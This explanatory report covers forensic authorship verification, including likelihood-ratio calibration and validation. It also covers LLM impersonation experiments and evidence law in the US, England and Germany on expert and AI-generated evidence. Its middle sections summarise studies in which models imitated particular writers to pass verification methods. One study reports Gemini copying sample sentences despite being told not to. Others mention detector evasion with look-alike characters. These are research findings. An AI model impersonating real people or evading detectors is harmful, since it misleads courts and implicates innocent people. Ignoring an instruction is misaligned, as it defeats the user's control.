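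A good score reflects both similarity, which is how well the questioned text fits the suspect's habits, and typicality, which is how well it fits everyone else's. Finding "of the" in both sets of emails means almost nothing, since everybody writes it. Finding "it is well established that" means more if most people in the population would write "it is known that". LambdaG estimates from the suspect's emails how probable each word or label is after the ones before it. It makes the same estimate from random samples of the population's sentences, and adds up the logarithms of the ratios:

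score = Σ log [P(word | suspect's grammar) ÷ P(word | population's grammar)]

The summed score looks like the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, but it greatly overstates the evidence. It counts each repetition of a habit as new evidence, although someone who has used a phrase once is likely to use it again in the same text. Barlow and colleagues found many scores between 50 and 100, when a score of 4 should mean that the evidence is 10,000 times more probable under one hypothesis than under the other.

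The analyst therefore has to calibrate the score, usually by running the method on pairs of texts whose writers are known and fitting a straight line:

log likelihood ratio = α + β × score

The pairs determine α and β, which shift and scale the score so that the ratios match the strength of evidence the scores provide.

An analyst might report that the language evidence is 30 times more probable if the suspect wrote the email than if someone else in the population did. Ghatpande and colleagues explain that an expert who said the suspect wrote it would be taking over a decision that belongs to the judge or jury.

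### Reading instead of counting

Many linguists have instead read texts closely for distinctive choices and given an opinion on authorship. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, calls this qualitative forensic stylistics and describes its best-known example, the case of the Unabomber, who sent bombs through the American post. Twelve expressions in his published manifesto, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", also appeared in the writings of Ted Kaczynski. Each one is ordinary, so the argument depends on how rarely another writer would use all twelve, which an analyst cannot determine by reading alone.

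Reading can also reveal things that counting misses. After murdering his wife Debbie, Jamie Starbuck sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. According to Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, linguists could tell his emails from hers because the two used semicolons for different grammatical purposes. Counting could have helped him, since LambdaG's raw score would have risen with each semicolon, as Barlow and colleagues point out, even though he used more of them than she ever had.

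A linguist's opinion based on reading has no known error rate unless someone tests the linguist on texts of known origin. Numerical methods also make errors, but anyone with suitable texts can measure how often.

### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

Accuracy is a poor summary of a method that reports how strong the evidence is. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 for the wrong hypothesis does far more damage in court than a ratio of 2. Researchers therefore use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which penalises each ratio (LR) according to how far it points in the wrong direction:

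cost = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1 ÷ LR) over same-writer pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-writer pairs]

A method that always reports a ratio of 1 gives the court no information, and its cost is 1, because log₂ 2 = 1. The cost approaches 0 as the ratios become very large for same-writer pairs and very small for different-writer pairs. A cost above 1 means the ratios are misleading on the whole, so the court would be better off without them.

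Suppose a method favors the correct answer for 80% of same-author pairs and 80% of different-author pairs, and always reports a likelihood ratio of 4 or ¼. Each correct result gets a penalty of log₂ 1.25, or 0.32, and each wrong one gets log₂ 5, or 2.32. The log-likelihood-ratio cost, which averages these penalties, is 0.72. If the method reported 100 or 1/100 instead, the penalties would be 0.01 for correct results and 6.66 for wrong ones, for an average of 1.34. Both versions are right equally often, but the second overstates the evidence so much that it scores worse than a method that always reports a ratio of 1, which has a cost of 1.

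### Results on human writing

Validation means running the whole method on texts of known authorship that resemble those in the case in genre, topic and length. The Impostors Method, a widely used technique, compares the questioned text with texts by other people. In research cited by Nini and colleagues, it correctly decided 92% of comparisons between chat logs when those other texts were also chat logs. Accuracy fell to 74% when they were blogs and to 54%, almost chance level, when they were business emails or academic articles.

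Their own validation of LambdaG covered twelve collections of English texts. In each collection, half the pairs of texts were by the same writer, and calibration used separate texts. The table shows five of the collections.

| Texts | Pairs | Same-writer pairs called a match | Different-writer pairs called a match | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 312 | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0.25 |
| Amazon reviews | 2,400 | 92.3% | 8.1% | 0.30 |
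| Business emails | 96 | 87.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| News articles | 2,662 | 65.2% | 24.2% | 0.81 |
| Academic papers | 280 | 75.0% | 18.6% | 0.89 |

The same LambdaG procedure gave a likelihood ratio of about 21 for a match between chat logs, which is strong evidence, but about 2.7 for a match between news articles, which is weak evidence. Authorship may be harder to verify in news and academic papers because both follow strict conventions.

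LambdaG was more accurate on academic papers than on news articles, but its log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr), which penalizes misleading likelihood ratios, was higher on the papers. Much of this came from poor calibration, since ideal calibration of the same scores would have given a Cllr of 0.64. Before calibration, the Cllr on academic papers was 18, so an expert who reported the raw scores would have badly misled the court.

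Ghatpande and colleagues tested Japanese, which this kind of research had not covered. They took two posts of about 1,000 characters from each of 2,287 bloggers and combined several methods, some based on counting features and others on neural networks. The best combination had a log-likelihood-ratio cost of 0.325. At the cut-off where false matches and missed matches were equally common, each had a rate of 9.3%. When two posts came from different bloggers, misleading likelihood ratios could reach about 65 in favour of a single writer. One ratio that supported the correct conclusion was about 10²⁸, higher than is typical even of DNA evidence. The researchers considered it implausible and a sign of instability.

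Results also depend on how much text is available for comparison. Barlow and colleagues ran a larger validation on 13,146 pairs from 15 collections, including LambdaG's original twelve. With only about 100 words of a person's text messages for comparison, the cost was above 0.9 for every form of calibration they tried. With thousands of words of someone's emails, it could fall below 0.1.

The amount of calibration data also affects the result. For emails and tweets, Barlow and colleagues had only 40 and 60 pairs to fit the line, and the cost sometimes rose above 1. They tried correcting the scores without any pairs, for example by multiplying each score by the share of words in the questioned text that occur only once, which shrinks the scores of repetitive texts. Averaged over the collections, this correction did at least as well as the fitted line in 45% of tests. It makes the method easier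 to use when suitable texts are scarce, but the researchers cannot yet fully explain why it works and say it still needs validation for each case.

Texts suitable for validation are often scarce. Few people can assemble hundreds of real threats by known writers, let alone in the suspect's dialect. Experts have no agreed rule for how closely the validation texts must resemble the case, so each has to choose and defend the choice against an opposing expert.

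### When the other writer could be a machine

A forensic likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses the analyst states. If these are "the suspect wrote it" and "another person wrote it", the calculation still produces a ratio when a machine wrote the text, even though both hypotheses are false.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the probability of the questioned email's style is 0.02 if the suspect wrote it, 0.0002 if another person did, and 0.01 if someone had a model imitate the suspect. The likelihood ratio is 100 against another person writing unaided but only 2 against an imitation. If the suspect is innocent and there is a 10% chance that the real sender used a model in this way, the probability of the evidence becomes

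0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00118

and the ratio falls from 100 to about 17. Nobody knows the true probability for an imitation in a real case, so an honest analyst might only be able to show how the result depends on it.

The opposite error is also possible if the suspect asked a chatbot to write the threat. The email will probably not resemble his earlier writing, so the comparison will point towards someone else. The suspect may indeed not have chosen the words, but the court probably wants to know who sent the threat.

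If a machine may have written a text, analysts must decide what to compare it with. A suspect's habits are fairly stable and can be sampled, but a model's style depends on its version, its instructions and any samples in the prompt, and the usual style changes between generations of models. The choice can be manageable if analysts know the possible models and how people use them. *Detecting "large language models fingerprint" for Japanese texts generated by six LLMs* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a classifier that identified which of six AI services had produced a public comment on a proposed government policy, with 97% accuracy. The collection had 50 texts from each service, including GPT-5, and the prompts gave only a role and a title. The researchers argue that forensic analysts should now consider a machine author, and that naming the service could give investigators a lead.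 But a real sender could have used a different service or prompt.

The suspect's known writings may also be partly machine text. If someone runs their work emails through an AI editor, the emails mix their own habits with the editor's. A threat they typed unaided might then look as if someone else wrote it. In the experiment by Shan and colleagues, machine editing mainly reduced the share of content words and so raised the share of function words, which many stylometric methods count. Mikros concludes that analysts can no longer assume that one person wrote a document without help.

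The validation texts give little indication of how large these effects are, because they are too old to have been written with a chatbot. The Japanese blog posts date from 2008 and 2009, and the tweets that Barlow and colleagues used are from 2014. The measured error rates therefore come from comparisons between texts that people wrote without AI help.

### Stylometry against readers

Stylometric features can also separate human from machine text without comparing it with a suspect's writing. The Japanese study by Zaitsu and colleagues tested software and ordinary readers on texts from the same collection of 100 human and 350 machine-written public comments. The software used function words, pairs of grammatical categories, and patterns within phrases. It learned from all the texts but one, classified the remaining one, and repeated this for every text. Its only error was to call one human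 comment machine-written, while the readers scored close to chance.

The comparison exaggerates the software's advantage. The software had learned from 449 labelled examples of this kind of text before each decision, while the readers had none and saw only eight of the shortest comments. Its machine-written examples also came only from models that were given a role and a title, without a sample comment to imitate. *Can we spot fake public comments generated by ChatGPT(-3.5, -4)?* (2024), an earlier experiment, included prompts with one human comment as a sample. The resulting texts were closer in style to human writing, and some overlapped with it slightly. Zaitsu and colleagues report about 90% accuracy on these texts, which came from models that are now old.

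### Imitations of a particular person

Imitating one person well enough to pass a forensic comparison is harder than avoiding a detector. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite a text in the style of real people whose emails, text messages or tweets it had seen. Their four kinds of prompt ranged from one sentence of instructions to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and versions and voted on them. They then used six verification methods to compare the results with the people's genuine writing.

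Most of the likelihood ratios were evidence against the target being the author, and the elaborate prompts did no better than the simple one. The methods rejected imitated tweets most strongly and imitated emails least. LambdaG and a version of the Impostors Method rejected imitations slightly less often than they rejected genuine texts by other people, so the imitations had some effect. AdHominem, a neural network, mostly gave ratios close to 1, which support neither conclusion about authorship.

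Other methods rejected imitations more reliably than they rejected other people's writing. LUAR, a neural network trained to recognise writers, had a rejection rate 69% higher on imitated emails than on genuine emails by someone else. This is partly because its rejection rate on the genuine emails was low. It must have been at most 59%, since no rate can exceed 100%, so LUAR attributed at least 41% of those emails to the wrong person.

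Zeng and Nini found that the imitations used a more varied vocabulary than the people they imitated. People repeat their favourite phrases, so a text without those repetitions stands out. Zeng and Nini suspect that LUAR and a similar network, STAR, were partly detecting machine text. If so, the networks were right for a reason that could stop applying when models learn to repeat themselves more naturally.

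The experiment was also narrow. It used GPT-4o, which was already an old model, and all the imitations within a genre were rewrites of one source text. For tweets and text messages, that source was a string of unrelated messages joined together, which may have made the imitations look unnatural whatever style the model aimed for.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six newer models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model was given three Amazon reviews by one person and wrote another in the same style about a different kind of product. Each model wrote four reviews for each of 100 reviewers, giving 2,400 texts in total. They used LUAR to measure how far each text was from the person's own reviews, and counted an imitation as successful if the distance was below the cut-off that best separated pairs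 of real texts by the same writer from pairs by different writers.

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and at most 1.5% for the others. On average, reviews by models other than Gemini were at least as far from the target's reviews as a stranger's would be.

Gemini's success came largely from copying. With the simpler prompt, its 200 reviews contained 743 sentences identical to sentences in the samples. When the researchers compared two sets of genuine reviews by each of the 100 people, they found only 58 such sentences. A second prompt strongly warned against copying, but Gemini still copied 690 sentences, and its success rate rose to 36%. An analyst who has the copied emails can find this kind of imitation with an ordinary text search, but one who has only the suspect's other emails would see a convincing match.

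Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 reviewers whose writing was most consistent, and consistency was also the best predictor of successful imitation, so the success rates might be lower for people whose style varies more. But they also deliberately used unskilled impostors, because they assumed that criminals would prefer simple prompts. They cite a 2025 experiment by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks with open models deceived verification systems up to 78% of the time.

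Other evidence suggests a determined imitator could do better than GPT-4o did. The paraphraser that Rivera Soto and colleagues trained to imitate individual Reddit users evaded every detector on single comments, although they tested detection rather than forensic comparison. In Desai and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 misattributed its own imitations to many of the Reddit users whose writing it was very familiar with. Nobody appears to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 against LambdaG or the Impostors Method.

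### Whether to use existing methods now

There is a good case for continuing to use these methods on suitable texts. A message typed on a phone in 2015 is very unlikely to be machine-written, so the error rates above apply if its genre and length match those of the texts tested. A recent message could be a machine imitation, but simple prompting has mostly failed to produce a convincing one. LambdaG also lets an analyst highlight the words that contributed most to the score, so both sides in a trial can check whether they look like personal habits. An unaided opinion can be misled by machine text just as easily and usually has no known error rate.

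Mikros argues that language still carries information about whoever produced it, but that the discipline must adapt its methods to remain credible, for example by measuring errors across diverse groups of writers. The strongest reason for caution is that a ratio well below 1 does not show whether another person or a machine chose the words, or whether the suspect gave the instructions. A ratio well above 1 can point to the wrong person if the real sender had access to the suspect's emails, as a spouse or colleague often does, and used a model to imitate them.

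Much of the evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Andrea Nini or Shunichi Ishihara co-wrote the validation studies of LambdaG and of the Japanese blogs, as well as the imitation experiments with GPT-4o and with the six newer models. Nini also helped develop LambdaG. Their results include unfavorable ones, such as the poor result on academic papers. Barlow and colleagues closely reproduced LambdaG's earlier figures, but Nini is one of those colleagues, so this is not an independent check.

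Before relying on a comparison of a recent text, an analyst could add two tests to the validation the case already needs. The analyst could have several current models imitate the suspect from samples the real sender might have had, and run some of the suspect's known writings through an AI editor. The report could then give one likelihood ratio comparing the suspect with another person as the author, and a separate one comparing the suspect with a machine. If the imitations scored about as high as the suspect's genuine emails, the second ratio would be close to 1, even if the first were large.

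## What courts require of expert evidence on authorship

In an American jury trial, the judge decides whether expert evidence on authorship, such as an analyst's comparison of a threatening email with a suspect's writing, is admissible, meaning that the jury may hear it. Admitting an expert's opinion does not mean the judge endorses it. The jury then decides the evidence's weight, or how much it should count, and may disregard it completely. These rules bind courts, so a school that lowers a grade because of a detector's score does not have to follow them.

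### The federal test in the United States

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court made federal trial judges responsible for keeping out unreliable scientific testimony. Mikros lists the factors that a judge may consider:

- whether anyone can test the technique
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
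- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for applying it
- how far the relevant scientific community accepts it

In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude the opinion of an engineer who had examined a burst tyre by sight and touch and blamed a defect. According to the official notes in the U.S. Code (2023), the decision extended the judge's duty to check reliability to all expert testimony, including testimony not based on science. A linguist who recognises machine text by reading it is in a similar position to the engineer. Under the same notes, an expert who relies mainly on experience has to explain how that experience leads to the conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis.

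JD Supra's *The Amended FRE 702* explains that since December 2023, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has required the party offering an expert to show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable principles and methods, and the expert's opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Many judges had been leaving it to the jury to decide, as questions of weight, whether the expert had a sufficient basis and had applied the method reliably. The official note calls this incorrect, according to Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*.

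Forensic evidence was one reason for amending Rule 702. Daniel Capra, who drafts amendments for the evidence rules committee, recalls in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that a report by the president's science advisers convinced him something had to be done about forensic testimony. The note that the committee proposed in 2021, which Team Evidence's *2023 Amendment* quotes, advised forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty.

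### An expert who says "a machine wrote this"

Suppose a publisher sues a writer who had promised to write a book unaided, and calls an expert to testify that a machine wrote it. If the expert used a detector, the publisher could meet the testing factor fairly easily, since anyone can run a detector on texts of known origin. But the expert's claim has to be specific enough to test. A detector that classifies wording provides no direct evidence about who supplied the ideas, and the contract might forbid machine help with either. An expert who reads for tells could be tested in the same way, but one who never has been would have no error rate to report, however experienced they were.

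To show that the detector has been tested in published work, the expert could cite independent audits of the main commercial detectors. But each audit covers particular versions of a detector and particular language models, and Pangram's ability to recognise GPT-5.4 changed completely within a few months in 2026. The writer's lawyer should therefore ask whether the published tests used the version of the detector that examined the book.

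The error rate that matters depends on who offers the evidence. A publisher using a detector's verdict against a writer needs a low false positive rate, and the best detectors have one for unedited human text. That rate doesn't apply if the writer asked a model to correct the grammar. In one test, Pangram flagged more than half of the lightly corrected essays. If the writer offers a "human" verdict as a defence, the relevant rate is how often the detector misses machine text. In Epoch AI's experiment, this was about one time in ten when models imitated a particular author.

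There are few common standards. Detector companies use percentages to mean different things, and researchers disagree about how much machine editing a text can contain and still count as human. An expert who chose the cut-off after seeing the disputed text's score would have a particular problem, because the measured error rates assume a cut-off fixed in advance.

Whether a detector is generally accepted depends on whose acceptance counts, since the people who build detectors may think better of them than forensic linguists do. Mikros argues that the uncertainties of detection raise concerns under *Daubert* and *Kumho Tire*. He cites the high false positive rate for people writing in a second language, though the best current detectors no longer seem to have this problem. He also cites evasion, for example by replacing letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. Evasion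 makes a "human" verdict less reliable but has little effect on the reliability of a "machine" verdict.

Even a good detector might not support an expert's conclusion that a machine wrote a particular book. If one book in 100 is machine-written, and a detector catches 95% of machine-written books and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, about half the books it flags will be human-written. A judge could reasonably find the method reliable, but the expert's conclusion would still go further than the method allows, which the fourth condition of Rule 702 is meant to prevent. The rule's "more likely than not" standard applies to whether the testimony meets the conditions for admission, not to whether a machine wrote the book.

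The expert would be safer reporting the detector's result together with its false positive and false negative rates on similar books. The jury could then weigh this evidence against the drafts, the contract and the writer's own account.

### States that ask for general acceptance

State courts have their own rules, and most now use a test similar to the federal one. Several, including those in New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania, still use the older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court rejected evidence from an early lie detector. Under *Frye*, a scientific method must be generally accepted in its field, so a low error rate helps only if it has led experts to accept the method.

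The *Frye* test could exclude evidence from a new detector with excellent results because researchers do not yet generally accept the detector. It could also let in weaker evidence, because courts in some states that use the test apply it only to novel scientific methods. In those states, a linguist who presents a reading of the text as professional experience may avoid the test, while a colleague who has measured the errors of a new program has to pass it.

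### Similarities without a conclusion

Judges can admit part of an expert's testimony and exclude the rest. In *United States v. Hines* (1999), a federal judge in Massachusetts let a handwriting expert point out similarities between a robber's note and the defendant's writing, but did not let her say that the defendant had written the note.

A federal court in New Jersey took the same approach to writing style in *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000). The government wanted James Fitzgerald, an FBI agent, to testify that the defendant had written threatening texts. The judge accepted that the method might be testable, but the government could not give an error rate, say how much text an analyst needed, or point to meaningful peer review. The judge therefore let Fitzgerald describe similarities between the threats and the defendant's known writings, and say how often he had seen a particular feature,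 but did not let him say who had written the threats.

This compromise keeps the expert's untested conclusion from the jury, but jurors must then reach their own with less information than the expert had. Shared features are meaningful only if they are rare in other people's writing. Fitzgerald's experience gave the jury some idea of how rare they were, but nobody had checked it against a collection of texts. Some current stylometric methods could supply what the judge found missing, at least for the kinds of text on which researchers have validated them.

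The compromise would probably work worse with machine text. An expert might show jurors the em dashes and vague conclusions in the writer's book without saying what they prove. Most jurors would be ordinary readers, who in experiments are barely better than chance at spotting machine text and are often most confident when they are wrong. If a judge admits testimony about tells at all, the expert should have to say how often each one appears in comparable human writing.

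### A detector's score without an expert

Instead of calling an expert, the publisher might have an editor testify that she pasted a chapter into a detector and that it returned "97% AI". Rule 702 governs expert testimony, and the editor would not claim to be an expert.

Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School sees a gap in the law because no federal or state rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, sees a similar problem when a witness "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system without knowing how it works. A party may even be able to offer the output directly, with a certificate showing that it came from the system but not that it is right.

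In its May 2025 report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) proposed a new Rule 707 and recommended asking for public comment on it. The vote was 8 to 1, with the Justice Department against, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, then redrafted the rule.

| | Published in August 2025 | Redrafted in May 2026 |
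|---|---|---|
| Covers | "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert | Products of artificial intelligence offered without an expert |
| Standard | The four conditions of Rule 702 | The same four, written into the rule |
| Expert to establish reliability | Not expressly required | Ordinarily required, but other proof is possible in exceptional circumstances |
| Advance notice to the other side | Not required | Required |

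Under the redraft, the editor's testimony would not be enough. The publisher would have to give the writer notice before trial and ordinarily call someone who could explain how the detector reliably produced its score. The committee's draft note lists what a judge would consider, and several items would be hard for a detector to meet. The judge would ask whether the system had been validated in circumstances similar to the case, and an 80-word product review is not similar to a 90,000-word novel. The judge would also ask whether anyone could reproduce the result, which might be impossible if the company has since updated its detector. Independent evaluators and the opposing party should have access to the system, and the opponent should know enough about how it works. Companies that keep their detectors' features secret to prevent evasion would have trouble with the last requirement.

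Under the draft note, a judge should also usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it. That would be a serious obstacle for detectors built on neural networks, but a party could overcome it by having an expert describe the training and by presenting validation studies that show a low error rate. Whether a judge admitted results from Pangram or GPTZero would therefore depend mostly on how closely the texts in those studies matched the disputed text.

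Some commenters thought a party should always need an expert, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. For detectors, always requiring an expert seems better, at least for now. A party can easily quote a low error rate from a published study, but it takes some expertise to see that the study used the wrong genre, an old model or no edited texts.

Those who addressed the committee also disagreed about whether parties were offering AI evidence without an expert. A witness in the committee's *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) had searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions this way. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already offering AI evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases. Both could be right, because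 some AI evidence, such as facial recognition, is not generative, and many trial rulings never appear in published opinions.

Bellin's article proposes a different remedy, the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered as true. The committee thinks the rule probably doesn't apply to AI output. The rule is meant to ensure that the person who made a statement can be cross-examined, and nobody can cross-examine a program. One could equally argue that this is a good reason to exclude the output.

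Rule 707 is not in force. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment and to consult technology experts in the autumn instead. LCJ, a group that campaigns on civil litigation rules, describes in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* a symposium scheduled for October on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, each judge must decide how to treat an unexplained score under general rules such as Rule 403, which allows judges to exclude evidence that would mislead or confuse the jury.

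### When a party calls the evidence itself fake

Machine authorship can also come up when one side says that a document is a forgery. Rule 901 sets a low standard for authenticating an email. The party offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the email is what the party says it is.

The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI, including text. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding the draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, had dealt with deepfake issues.

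Even a correct detector score would be poor evidence of fabrication, because many people now draft genuine emails with a chatbot. An email that ChatGPT wrote is still the defendant's if the defendant sent it. Server records or a witness would usually be better evidence of who sent it than the email's style.

A party also can't simply tell the jury that messages are easy to fake. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to allow a demonstration of how easily someone could forge a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. An argument that a chatbot could have written a text would probably fail for the same reason unless there was some sign that one had.

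Whichever rule applies, people eventually have to judge what is genuine. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier argue that the federal rules assume these people can tell genuine from synthetic media, or at least recognise when they cannot (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). For text, experiments with ordinary readers contradict both assumptions.

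### England and Wales

English criminal courts apply a similar test under their own rules. Under Part 19 of the Criminal Procedure Rules, experts owe their duty to the court, not to the side that pays them. Their reports must describe the range of opinion on a disputed matter and include what the court needs to decide whether the expert's opinion is reliable enough to admit. A practice direction lists factors for judging reliability, such as the quality of the data, the validity of the method, and whether the expert has taken proper account of the method's margin of uncertainty. Since 2023, the Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code of practice has also required validated methods for the forensic activities it covers.

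English juries have heard linguists testify about authorship. In 2008 a jury convicted David Hodgson of murdering Jenny Nicholl, whose phone had sent text messages after she disappeared. The linguist Malcolm Coulthard testified that the messages' style was unlike hers and consistent with Hodgson's. For example, they used "me" and "meself" for "my" and "myself", as Hodgson did. This testimony is close to what the judge in *Van Wyk* allowed, since "consistent with" does not name the writer.

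English judges have been more doubtful about numbers. In *R v T* (2010), a murder case, an expert had compared a shoe mark at the scene with the defendant's trainers. His notes contained a likelihood ratio, calculated from estimates of how common the sole pattern, size and wear were, but his report gave only a verbal conclusion. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the jury and the defence had not known about the calculation, and the figures behind it were too uncertain. It held that experts should not use such a formula to reach their opinions where there is no firm statistical base.

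Many statisticians and forensic scientists criticised the ruling. They argued that an expert who says the evidence gives "moderate support" has to weigh the same two probabilities, and that writing them down lets the other side challenge them. Their argument seems right, but the court's concern about data is also reasonable. The frequency of a shoe-sole pattern differs greatly between the shoes a forensic laboratory receives and the shoes people buy, just as the frequency of a phrase differs between journalists and 17-year-olds.

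Likelihood ratios in stylometry now have better empirical support than those for shoe marks had in *R v T* in 2010. Methods such as LambdaG calibrate their ratios on pairs of texts by known writers, and researchers have measured how often the results mislead. An analyst could show an English court that a ratio of 21 for chat logs is based on hundreds of such pairs. The objection in *R v T* still has force against a ratio that compares the suspect with a machine, because the reference data would depend on an unknown model and prompt.

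### Germany

German criminal courts rely less on a threshold for admitting experts. The court normally selects the expert itself, and the judges evaluate all the evidence freely but must explain their verdict in writing. In serious cases, they sit with lay members instead of a separate jury. If an expert used a method that is not standardised, the judgment must set out the findings and reasoning behind the opinion so that an appeal court can check them.

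A German judge could therefore hear an expert on machine authorship without first deciding whether the method would satisfy *Daubert*. The judge would instead address error rates in the written judgment, and merely repeating a detector's percentage there would risk having the verdict overturned. Courts can still refuse evidence that is completely unsuitable. In 1998 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that this description applied to the polygraph, which developed from the machine in *Frye*.

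## Court rulings and public disputes over suspected machine text

Rules on expert evidence have so far played little part in disputes about suspected machine text. Most of these disputes concern essays, references and letters, and judges, teachers and editors, not forensic analysts, assessed the wording.

| Dispute | Text | Evidence of machine writing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, 2024 | Character reference for a defendant | Judge's reading | Judge doubted its weight |
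| Christchurch, 2026 | Letters of apology | Judge's reading | Judge not persuaded |
| Munich, 2023 | Application essay | Examiners' reading, an earlier essay, a 45% score | Applicant stayed excluded |
| Munich, 2024 | Application essay | Examiners' reading, uneven passages, a 71% score | Applicant stayed excluded |
| New York, 2026 | History essay | Professor's reading, a 100% score, a disputed admission | Judge annulled the finding |
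| Massachusetts, 2024 | History project | Detector score, revision history, invented books | School's penalty stayed in place |
| Short story prize, 2026 | Winning story | Public accusations | Author cleared |

### Letters that judges doubted

When Majad Khan was sentenced for obtaining property by deception in the Supreme Court of the Australian Capital Territory, the defence submitted a character reference from his brother. LSJ's *ChatGPT infiltrates Australian courtroom* reports why Justice David Mossop doubted it. The writer claimed to have known Khan "both personally and professionally for an extended period", an odd way for a brother to describe their relationship. The reference also praised Khan's dislike of mess at length without giving an example. Mossop found this "strongly suggestive of the involvement of a large language model".

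The missing family relationship is better evidence than the vague, repetitive praise, which was common in references long before 2022. A brother writing in any language is unlikely to leave out the relationship when introducing himself, but a model would if someone had simply asked it for a reference for Khan. Someone copying a template might leave it out too.

Khan's lawyer said that the reference had gone through computer translation, not a language model. The two explanations overlap, since a translation program also chooses the wording and many people now translate with chatbots. Mossop accepted that something might have been lost in translation but considered both methods undesirable in a reference. He said that if a model had been used, the court could hardly tell what weight to give the reference's facts and opinions. He therefore didn't have to establish who had written it. Khan received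 a suspended sentence of 21 months and 15 days and a $6,000 fine.

The law firm Meridian Lawyers notes that Mossop also said in the ruling that lawyers should find out how a reference was written and be able to tell the court. Asking how a reference was written is more reliable than judging its style, because the person who wrote it is usually available to answer questions.

A judge in New Zealand had similar doubts about two letters of apology in February 2026. LawFuel's *Judge vs ChatGPT* describes the sentencing of a woman who had pleaded guilty to arson and other offences after causing more than $500,000 of damage to her rented home. She had written one letter to the judge and another to the victims, and Judge Tom Gilbert was not convinced by them. LawFuel advises lawyers that a letter that reads like ChatGPT's work probably is. That may often be true, but apologies to a court are formulaic,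 and a remorseful person who writes badly has a good reason to ask for help.

### Two application essays in Munich

In August 2023 the Technical University of Munich excluded an applicant from a master's programme because it believed he had used AI to write the required English-language essay. He asked the Munich Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgericht, or VG) for a provisional place, and the court refused in November. VG München's *Kein Zugang zu Masterstudium* (2023) gives the court's reasons.

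The university's software had marked 45% of the text as very probably machine-written. A professor and a colleague then read the essay and found it much shorter than nearly all the others, though it covered every relevant point. It was also tightly structured and free of spelling and punctuation errors. The applicant's unsuccessful essay from the year before had a simpler vocabulary and was repetitive. The university also had ChatGPT write on the same topic and pointed to similarities in structure and conclusion.

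The court placed the burden of proof on the university but allowed it to use prima facie proof, which lets a court infer cheating from facts that, in general experience, typically indicate it. The other side can defeat the inference by showing that a different explanation is a serious possibility. The applicant had a very good first degree and had spent five months at an American university. The judges thought this background could explain an essay at the top of the usual range, but not one that the examiners placed outside it.

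The judges trusted the examiners' experience of marking many student texts, but in experiments such experience has not helped much in identifying machine text. In Ramos's review, lecturers who judged excerpts resembling German theses were only about 1.6 times as likely to suspect a machine text as a human one. If one applicant in eight had used a model, such a lecturer's suspicion would raise the probability that a particular essay was machine-written to only about 18%.

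The Munich examiners had more evidence than those lecturers, including other applicants' essays on the same task and the man's own earlier attempt. The earlier essay is probably the best evidence, though someone who has failed once has a reason to prepare more carefully. The two essays would also have differed if a friend or a paid ghostwriter had helped with the new one. The university's rule prohibited any outside help, so the court did not need to decide whether the help came from a person or a machine. The evidence that he did not write the essay alone is stronger than the evidence that a machine wrote it.

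A second applicant to the university lost in May 2024, in VG München's *Erfolgloser Eilantrag auf Zulassung zu einem Masterstudiengang* (2024). The software had flagged 71% of his essay. The examiners found that the flagged passages were dense, logical and free of errors, while the others contained mistakes typical of a German speaker, such as "united Kingdom". In the earlier case, the examiners had objected that the whole essay was too good.

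The applicant objected that the software treats mistakes as a sign of human writing. If so, it will tend to mark passages without mistakes, whoever wrote them. The court replied that he had not tried to show that the marked passages contained similar mistakes. This does not answer the objection, because if he is right, those passages would contain few mistakes.

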